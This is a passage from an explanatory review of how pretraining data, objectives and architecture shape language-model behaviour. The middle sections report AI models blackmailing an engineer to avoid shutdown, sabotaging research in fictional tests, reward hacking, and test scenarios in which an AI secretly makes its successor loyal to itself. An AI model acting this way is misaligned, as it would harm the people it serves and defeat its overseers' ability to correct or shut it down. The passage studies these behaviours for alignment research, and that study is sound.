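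Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction for concept $i$, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Developers can alter the concept without disturbing the others when the value is near 0, but not when it is near 1. If toxicity overlapped heavily with medicine, for example, suppressing insults would also damage medical writing. In a toy transformer that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

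The evidence for this in Olmo-1B is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to attention-head activity were about one percentage point better at detecting toxicity in the model trained with 25% forum posts than in the model trained only on clean data. This difference is consistent with a clearer representation of toxicity, but it does not show that the representation caused the improvement after DPO.

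The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the versions with forum posts also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens. A version with extra neutral text would have shown how much of the benefit came from quantity. Strong steering also damaged general prediction more in the 10% model (loss rose to 3.23) than in the clean model (2.88). The benefit was greatest at around 10% forum text for steering and 15% for DPO, and nobody knows whether similar proportions would suit a model trained on trillions of tokens.

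### Text about AI systems

Pretraining text also contains many discussions of AI, including research papers, news and science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on many accounts of misbehaving AI becomes more likely to misbehave when told it is an AI assistant. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

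The study compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and mid-trained on another 50 billion. The first was trained on ordinary text. The second was trained on ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed. A filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and repeats of other documents replaced them. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

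The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect extends to new situations.

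| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. The effect extended to the textbook questions, and memory of particular scenarios cannot explain that. However, the two sets of questions share an author and a format, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

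The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. On the article questions, the model trained on extra examples of misconduct had essentially no preference, since its rate was close to the 50% that random choice would give. On the textbook questions, the documents made no difference. Removing text about AI lowered the rate considerably, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about hostile robots, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

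Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with aligned documents did so 9% of the time, so the advantage survived. But the model with extra documents about misconduct now did better than the model with ordinary text, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues observed, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

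The alignment training was modest by commercial standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not deception or power-seeking by the model. Training aimed at the behaviours in the test might have closed more of the gap. Some researchers expect that heavier alignment training would overwhelm any such influence from pretraining, and this experiment cannot show whether they are right.

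The aligned documents somewhat lowered scores on tests of general ability. After alignment training, the average across seven tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45, and the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the team trained only one model per condition and could not tell how much of these differences was ordinary variation between runs.

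### A small dose late in training

In the main experiment, the model with aligned documents trained on 5 billion synthetic tokens during pretraining and another 500 million during mid-training. Tice and colleagues also made two versions with less synthetic data, both starting from the ordinary pretraining run. One received only the 500 million synthetic tokens in mid-training. The other completed ordinary mid-training and then trained on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training.

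After SFT and DPO, the model that received aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The rate was nearly as low, at 15.2%, for the model that received them only at the end, although it saw less than a tenth as much synthetic text. Before alignment training, late insertion had a larger effect than insertion throughout, for both good and bad examples.

This makes it less daunting for a developer to intervene through data selection. A team can test a set of documents on an existing base model and discard the result if it does not work, without repeating the main pretraining run. The team will still have to redo the alignment training.

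The reason the early documents added so little is less clear. The model that had them throughout also processed the same 500 million tokens in mid-training, so the 5 billion earlier tokens made almost no difference. Later training may have overwritten their effect, or a model already familiar with such documents may learn less from the last batch. Tice and colleagues offer no firm explanation. They also report that the model with misconduct documents throughout seemed to become more aligned during mid-training, while it was still processing more of them. With one run per condition, a two-point gap after alignment training is not evidence that either schedule is better.

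The increase in misalignment from the bad examples persisted after SFT and DPO when the team added them late in training, but not when they were spread throughout. Text about hostile AI can therefore have a lasting effect on a model of this size, at least when concentrated near the end of training.

### The Claude blackmail investigation

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that models from several developers behaved badly in fictional tests. In the best-known test, a model handling a company's email learned that it was about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of its later investigation for general readers.

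The full account is by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), also under the title *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had rewarded such conduct by accident.
2. Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as the training meant to make it more capable.
3. The safety training had a gap, so in this situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

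They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own through an email system. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety training had tied good conduct to the Claude character, and that without the name the model treated the scenario as a dramatic story about some other AI.

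They also ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, using only tasks that target harmlessness. Misconduct fell during the run, even in a version with no special preparation, whereas it should have risen if those tasks had been rewarding blackmail. Anthropic says the decrease in a scaled-down run of this kind was slight and levelled off early, which suggests that the existing safety training was failing to correct the behaviour.

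The other evidence comes from repairs. All the figures below are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the base models.

| Repair | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations | Claude Sonnet 4, average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| SFT on similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | Claude Sonnet 4, average of three tests | 22% | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
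| SFT on advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4, average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Synthetic documents about Claude's principles, with stories about admirable AI | Base model with brief chat training, blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

To get responses that reasoned about ethics, the team added an instruction to the system prompt while generating them and removed it before training. The advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only advises, were even more efficient, at only 3 million tokens against about 85 million for the best set of imitation scenarios. Much depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants Claude to behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

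In the last experiment in the table, one model was trained on documents before a short round of SFT on generic conversations, and the comparison model received only the SFT. The stories were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also prepared versions of a small model with and without such documents, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better after it.

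A model can do well on the blackmail test just because it trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such scenarios and its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Haiku 4.5 also trained on scenarios like those in the test, so its score, like Sonnet 4.5's, is weak evidence of good conduct in general. Later models did not train on them, so their scores are more informative.

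### Does the repair reveal the cause?

Anthropic publicly claimed more than the experiments showed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as tracing the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The headline of Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026), is blunter. This explanation combines the claim that the behaviour came from pretraining, not later training, with the claim that a particular kind of pretraining text produced it.

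The first claim has reasonable support. The comparison model that blackmailed in 65% of trials had only brief supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining and no reinforcement learning, so faulty rewards were probably not necessary for the behaviour. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the SFT conversations came from Anthropic's production training mix and could have carried over its habits.

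The second of the three explanations remains largely untested. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on harmlessness tasks, so they could not have seen a bad habit develop from training on other tasks, such as difficult programming problems. Such training might have strengthened a tendency already in the base model, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

If safety training leaves a behaviour in place in some settings, that also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers on misconduct linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Ordinary alignment training made the model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. Similarly, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code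 and then on harmless conversations behaved better on the standard test but still misbehaved under a prompt about coding. In both cases, the misconduct that remained after chat training had emerged from training after the base model.

In the reward hacking experiment, the researchers eliminated the misconduct with documents in the style of pretraining text that broke the association between cheating and bad character. Such documents can evidently counteract a tendency that later training brought out. Anthropic's stories about admirable AI also came after the original pretraining. Their success shows that expectations about AI characters can influence blackmail, but not that hostile AI characters had caused it.

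*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay named after the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about, makes this objection to the second claim. In the comments, its author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and played a wronged employee in a scenario whose details all pointed towards blackmail. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on many stories about well-behaved AI could have overwhelmed the original tendency.

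A commenter defends Anthropic by arguing that where a behaviour comes from and how best to fix it are separate questions. The advice conversations may work better than stories even if stories were the source, and the effect of the stories at least shows that the mechanism is plausible. This is a fair reply to the objection that the success of the advice conversations counts against Anthropic's explanation. But Anthropic claimed much more than plausibility, and the explanation based on human blackmailers is plausible too.

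Tice and colleagues ran the nearest independent test of the claim, and their results give it mixed support. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, and documents about misconduct had a lasting effect when they were added late in training. When the same documents were spread throughout training, as science fiction is in an ordinary corpus, they raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points on matching questions, and the effect did not survive alignment training. The study also used models far smaller than Claude and did not include the blackmail test.

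Anthropic could test its explanation more directly by changing only the suspect text. It could train one model with stories about hostile AI replaced by equally dramatic stories without AI, and another with stories about human blackmailers replaced instead. Both models, along with a control trained on the unchanged text, would then go through the original Claude 4 alignment training. Blackmail should fall mainly in the first model if Anthropic is right, and mainly in the second if Claude was imitating human characters. If it falls in neither, each kind of story might be enough to produce blackmail on its own, so Anthropic would need to test a model trained without either kind before looking for the source in later training.

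## Pretraining objective and architecture

After choosing the training text, developers decide what the model will predict from it and how to arrange the computation, and they usually make these two decisions together. GPT-style models combine next-token prediction with causal attention. BERT, an older model from Google, combines masked language modelling with full attention, in which every position can draw on every other. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore means comparing different objectives and architectures at once, and often different training text as well, as happened with OLMo and T5.

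Researchers have come closest to separating these influences by studying one narrow failure of memory.

### The reversal curse

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'", an invented fact from one of the standard tests. It can then complete a sentence about what Barrington directed, but it usually fails when given the title and asked for the director. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. It affects facts that a model must recall from its weights. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often infer the reverse if the sentence is in the prompt.

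At least three features of a language model could explain the reversal curse. The training text may give the fact in only one order. The objective is to predict text from left to right, so when the name comes first in the text, the model is trained to produce the title from the name but never the name from the title. Causal attention prevents the model from using later words when it processes earlier ones. Because a standard model has all three features, we cannot tell from its failure which of them is responsible.

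Early research on the reversal curse pointed to the pretraining objective. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, attributed the problem partly to it. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analysed a one-layer transformer and found that training on "A is B" strengthens the link from A to B but not from B to A. But to find out which feature is responsible, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant.

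### Reversing the text

*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) used made-up pairs of token sequences to test whether models fail to answer questions backwards because their training text runs in only one direction. The models trained on every pair and on some of the questions about them, then answered new questions in both directions. Ordinary next-token training gave 100% accuracy forwards and 0% backwards. Adding a copy of each sequence with its tokens in reverse order left backward accuracy at 0%.

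The reversed copies failed because a name usually has several tokens. Reversing the tokens teaches a model to produce "Barrington Daphne", but the correct answer is "Daphne Barrington". When the researchers reversed the order of whole names and kept the tokens inside each name in order, the model solved the task. For this fix, a developer must first find the names and also mark the reversed passages. In a test of relations that hold in only one direction, the model confused the two directions in 44% of cases when the reversals were unmarked and in none when they were marked.

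Reversing all the training text would probably just change the direction of the reversal curse. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models trained from scratch on fully reversed text can learn about as fast as ordinary ones. Such a model would be trained to predict earlier words from later ones, so it should have trouble with questions that give the earlier words and ask for the later ones.

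Training text can also help a model answer reversed questions without containing any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 invented marriages. When trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model scored about zero on questions such as who Bob's wife is. The researchers then added statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy rose to about 50%, with the same objective and causal attention.

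The effect was fragile. The model learned nothing about reversal when the first kind of statement was replaced with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice". Accuracy was almost 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for names of three tokens. Accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% in the settings tested, depending on how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that a left-to-right model can answer a reversed question only if its training text includes the reversed fact.

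### Changing what the model predicts

The case against the objective starts with two ways of writing the probability that A and B occur together:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

The joint probability of A and B can be factorised as $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ or as $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$. The two products are equal, so $P(A \mid B)$ can be calculated from the other three terms. However, next-token training on "A is B" improves only the model's estimate of the first product, and does not make the network do this calculation.

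Kitouni and colleagues compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masking. The first hides a fixed share of the tokens, as BERT's training does. The second hides a share chosen at random for each text, from almost none to almost all, so the model learns to predict any part of a text from any other part. They used the made-up pairs and biographies of 10,000 fictional people, where the backward task is to recover a name from a birth date.

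| Training | Pairs, forward | Pairs, backward | Biographies, forward | Biographies, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Masking at a random rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Fixed-rate masking scored 21% forwards and 22% backwards on the pairs, so it removed the difference between the directions but did badly at both. Kitouni and colleagues explain that a name can be longer than the stretch of text the model has learned to fill in. BERT has full attention, so this result also shows that lifting the causal restriction is not enough to do well in both directions.

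The main comparison used a different architecture for each objective, so it is hard to tell from that comparison alone whether the objective or the architecture caused the differences. The team also ran every objective on one shared architecture, with an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output, and reports consistent results. This is good evidence that the objective itself makes a difference.

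The difference was much smaller on real text. In a test on Wikipedia passages, a model with 100 million weights trained by random-rate masking scored 7.9% on backward questions, against 4.3% for next-token training, but it scored lower on forward questions, at 11% against 14%. Random-rate masking is a harder task, and the backward scores on the biographies were still improving long after the forward scores had reached 100%.

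### Keeping the causal mask

Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA start from fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, in any order. Several teams have found that these models are less prone to the reversal curse than ordinary models. But LLaDA differs from an ordinary model in both objective and attention, so we can't tell from its success which difference is responsible.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) changed the prediction task but kept causal attention. For a fact "A is B", the model received a copy with A hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and only the complete sentence counted towards the training loss. To predict A there, the model had to use B, which it had already processed in the masked copy, so it did not need information from any later position. Most facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test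 used facts that had appeared in only one direction.

| Test | Masking, full attention | Next token with a masked copy, causal attention | Either method, with A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Models trained with standard next-token prediction scored close to zero on these tests. The middle column therefore shows that a model with causal attention can answer reversed questions, at least when it is trained to recover A from B. The last column shows that full attention doesn't help if the model is never trained to do this.

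In the nonsense and celebrity tests, the masking model was BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the causal model was an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The higher scores in the first column could therefore come from differences in pretraining or size rather than from full attention.

Models that could answer in both directions behaved as if they had learned two facts, one for each direction, rather than one reversible fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found no sign that the two were closely connected. A simple classifier could not tell apart the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from that fact to certain other facts, although it could have missed a more complicated connection.

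Jeon and colleagues found a gap in the usual explanation for diffusion models. Masking "A is B" can teach a model to fill the blank in "[blank] is B", but the reversed question is "B is [blank]", with the blank on the other side. The objective does not explain why learning one should help with the other. In a one-layer model, they write the support that B gives to the answer A as

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

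where $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly B suggests A, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much attention the blank at position $i$ pays to B at position $j$. Moving the blank changes $\alpha$. Whether it also changes $Y$ depends on the position encoding, the part of the architecture that represents word order. Absolute encodings add a position signal to each token, so what the model learns about B is partly tied to where B was. Relative encodings, such as RoPE and ALiBi, only affect how attention is distributed, so the model can reuse $Y$ in either order.

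They tested this by changing only the position encoding in a small diffusion model trained on facts in one order. With sequences of ten tokens, accuracy on reversed questions was 11.5% with absolute encoding, 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi. Forward accuracy was at least 98% with all three. An ordinary next-token model scored 0% on the reversed questions. In LLaDA itself, fine-tuning on statements about parents and children in one order steadily raised the probability of the right answer to the reversed question, though that probability stayed lower than for the forward question.

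### Which explanation survives

Causal attention is the weakest of the three explanations for the reversal curse, since models can overcome the curse with it and fail without it. The left-to-right objective is the strongest, but only in the narrower sense that ordinary training on "A is B" never requires the model to produce A from B. The text also contributes, because it states the fact in only one direction. Either adding reversed text that keeps names intact or changing the prediction task can remove the curse, so it depends on both causes, as the flattery of the invented Model A did.

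Even this combination does not always produce the curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard causal transformers on facts in which each person and relation had its own single symbol. The training data included both directions of the facts for one group of people and only one direction for another. On the missing directions, the models achieved a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 means it always ranked second. When the researchers gave the same people two-token names that overlapped, as human names do, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

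Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer represents a person differently when it reads their name than when it predicts it, and that learning about one person disturbs what it has stored about others with similar names. A design that predicted whole concepts instead of tokens recovered much of the ability, but did worse as more people shared a name. These results and Ma's, for names of different lengths, are strong evidence that the way names break into tokens also matters.

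A full test to separate the effects of objective and attention would train four models, pairing each prediction order (left-to-right or any-order) with each type of attention (causal or full). In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts tokens in any order but keeps causal attention, a combination such comparisons usually lack. It learned more slowly at first than a left-to-right model with the same architecture. Using left-to-right order for 10% of its training improved its predictions in both left-to-right and random orders.

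Its predictions were less accurate than those of a full-attention diffusion model, apparently because they depended on the order in which it received the context. Averaging its predictions over several orders removed the difference. Xue and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and speed in models of up to about 350 million weights, but did not test reversal. A reversal test on these models would take few resources and would help show how much full attention adds.

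### Position bias

Causal attention more plausibly causes position bias, where a model uses material in the middle of a long input less well. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. It answered about 76% correctly when that document came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. It answered 56% correctly with no documents, so providing them didn't help when the answer was in the middle. Current models do far better on tests like this, but the pattern still helps separate causes.

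Part of it can be calculated for an untrained model. With small random weights, attention scores are all close to zero, so each position spreads its attention about evenly over the positions it can reach. With five positions and two layers, the last position contains equal parts of all five after the first layer. In the second layer it averages the five positions again, but position 2 is now half made up of position 1, position 3 is one-third, and so on. Position 1 is therefore counted several times.

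Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. The table gives the share of the last position's final state that comes from each position, assuming that a layer's input and its attention output count equally. In the last row, attention also halves with each step of distance, as a simple stand-in for a position encoding that favours nearby text.

| Untrained two-layer model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
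|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, residual connections | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Causal attention, no residual connections | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Causal attention, residual connections | 21% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 36% |
| The same, with attention halving at each step | 4% | 7% | 12% | 20% | 57% |

With full attention, all the earlier positions have equal weight. The causal mask shifts weight towards the start, and the residual connection gives the last position a large share, so the positions in between get less. The distance penalty here is steep enough to remove the start's advantage, but a gentler penalty or more layers would restore some of it.

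Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general result about these opposing effects in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Causal masking favours early positions more strongly with each layer, while positional encodings that weaken attention over distance favour nearby positions. The balance depends on the number of layers and the strength of the encoding.

Training can then change the balance, because a model learns where useful information tends to be. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on memory tasks, some requiring items from anywhere in a list and others only the most recent ones. Training on both produced the familiar dip in recall for items in the middle. The advantage for recent items came directly from the tasks that required them. The advantage for early items appeared even though the other tasks required every position equally, and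 Salvatore and colleagues attribute it partly to the models' left-to-right design.

Training data can also reduce position bias in an existing model. An, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long input, and its scores then depended much less on the answer's position. Although the architecture introduces a bias before training begins, developers may not need a new architecture to correct it.

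### Why a well-trained model makes false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pretraining objective leads models to make false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true. The argument applies to any model that learns a probability distribution over text and fits it well, including models that are not transformers or do not predict text from left to right.

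They compare writing with an easier task, in which a judge has to decide whether a statement is valid. Half the statements come from true text, and half are errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of cases it gets wrong, then the rate at which the model writes errors satisfies

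$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ is the number of valid statements and is usually far smaller than $|E|$. $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their true frequency.

If the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the possible errors, each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model must write them at least 10% of the time. If the judge wrongly rejects true statements, the model has given them too little probability, and the missing probability must be elsewhere. Valid statements below the threshold can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of it, and miscalibration can account for $\delta$, so the rest must be on errors.

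Birthdays show how large the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about the birthdays of 20% of the people it is asked about. The judge can only guess on those people and gets half the cases wrong, which is 10% of all cases. Doubling that gives a minimum error rate of about 20%. A developer can estimate the share of such people from the training text, because the proportion of facts that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the proportion that never occur. A better architecture cannot help with a birthday that is not in the data and follows no pattern.

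The best reply is that a model does not have to answer. A model that gave the birthdays it knew and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit ordinary text badly, so $\delta$ would be large and the bound would be weak. Kalai and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to well-calibrated base models. For finished assistants, they attribute much of the problem to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, since guessing then has a better expected score than writing "I don't know". They propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points.

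So the objective explains why a base model guesses, but not why an assistant continues to. The bound is also only a minimum error rate. A model with the reversal curse can fail on a fact that occurred thousands of times in its training text, so rarity doesn't explain that failure. Retrieval is another way to avoid errors, because it can supply the missing fact.

### Does bias follow from the aim?

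Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, makes a similar argument about harmful bias. A language model is good to the extent that its probabilities match those of human text. People's stereotypes affect what they write, so a model that matches their text closely will learn the stereotypes along with the grammar.

Resnik compares three statements about nurses: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, while the other two happen to be true at present. Using the third to guess who at a party is a nurse would often be unacceptable. Resnik argues that pretraining has no basis for separating the three, because each is just a pattern in how often words occur together. Later training may teach a model to avoid biased answers without removing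 the bias from its internal representations. He cites Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models expressed positive stereotypes of African Americans when asked directly but still showed prejudice against speakers of African American English.

Resnik's argument is a persuasive explanation of why bias is the default. His claim that bias is "inevitable" is harder to defend, because the objective only trains the model to match the text, and developers choose the text. Resnik notes that his argument depends on training sets continuing to contain large amounts of biased human writing. Tice and colleagues kept the same objective and changed how often a model chose misaligned actions by adding or removing training documents. Bias therefore comes from the objective and the data together, and either could in principle be changed.

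The claim that text gives no basis for the distinction is also too strong. People often write about which inferences are unfair, and a model that predicts such writing well has to learn something about the distinction. Resnik accepts that models can describe the norm but replies that describing it is not the same as following it. He is right, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model follows the norm, because the definition of a language model doesn't determine that.

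### What the choice of architecture leaves unchanged

Many things a model learns seem to depend little on its pretraining objective or architecture. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT models on the same text with five objectives. Some were sensible, such as restoring hidden words, and others were deliberately odd, such as predicting a number calculated from a hidden word's character codes. After fine-tuning, the model trained to restore words averaged 79.8 on a set of language tasks, and the model trained on character codes averaged 75.2. Even a model trained to predict random labels averaged 56.4.

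On tests for grammatical information in the models' internal representations, the character-code model sometimes did better than the model trained to restore words. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size may matter more than the objective. But both kinds of test involve further training, so they measure what someone can extract from a model afterwards. They would not detect differences in the facts a model can recall unaided, which is where the reversal curse appears.

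*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on architecture. The researchers measured the probabilities that more than 1,400 model checkpoints gave to over 110,000 tokens of English. The models were transformers and two recurrent alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. They had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and were trained on two datasets.

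Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in these probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the context. All the models went through similar phases, in which their predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences, matching each too closely for a time.

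This leaves little for architecture to explain in the prediction of ordinary words. A developer who switched from a transformer to Mamba and kept the same text should expect much the same course of learning. But 98% is the highest figure, not a typical one, and the share of variance is a poor measure of importance because the total is dominated by words that are fairly predictable from frequency and context. If one token in a thousand were the answer to a reversed question, a model could get all of them wrong and the overall figure would hardly change.

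The study also compares only models that predict the next token from earlier ones. Its agreement across three architectures therefore doesn't show what would happen if the objective changed or if the models could also use later text. It covers only pretraining, so it does not test whether different architectures respond alike to alignment training. Word probabilities in ordinary English also don't show how a model uses a document in the middle of a long prompt, or whether it agrees with a user who is wrong. A small architectural choice can still matter a great deal for behaviours like these, as the change of position encoding did in Jeon's experiment.

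## Alignment training

A base model can continue most kinds of text, so a behaviour that becomes common during alignment training may not have started there. The training might create the behaviour, amplify a latent tendency, or expose something the base model already did under other prompts. It can also suppress a behaviour the base model had.

### Create, amplify, expose or suppress

Measuring two rates before and after the training usually distinguishes these effects. The ordinary rate is how often the behaviour occurs when people make plain requests. The elicited rate is the highest rate an investigator can reach without teaching the behaviour, for example by trying many prompts and formats or by briefly fine-tuning the model on neutral conversations. The figures below are invented and are again the number of unworkable business plans, out of a hundred, that the model endorses.

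| Effect of alignment training | Base model, ordinary | Base model, elicited | Tuned model, ordinary | Tuned model, elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates flattery | 2 | 3 | 40 | 42 |
| Amplifies it | 12 | 15 | 40 | 42 |
| Exposes it | 2 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Suppresses it | 40 | 42 | 3 | 38 |

If the last figure in the table were 3 instead of 38, it would probably mean that the training had removed the flattery rather than suppressed it. An example of suppression is circuit breaking in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, which mostly suppressed the biology knowledge they studied.

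The hardest effect to establish is that alignment training created a behaviour. The rate at which prompts elicit the behaviour from the base model is only a lower bound, and someone may later find a better prompt. For example, plain-text questions later elicited the cue-following that Gupta and colleagues found in base models.

The difference between creating a behaviour and amplifying it is also one of degree, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. This matters most for reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model writes. If a model uses a certain metaphor once in 1,000 answers, a run with 100,000 answers will contain about a hundred examples to reward. If it uses the metaphor once in a billion answers, the run will almost certainly contain none. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't depend on the model producing the metaphor first, because developers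 supply the text.

Another test is to apply the same alignment training to a different base model. A habit that the training created should appear there too, whereas one that it amplified should depend on what the base model already does.

### Where the goblins came from

Alignment training accidentally gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins, and the case is unusually well documented. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

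A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, set by a system prompt that asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

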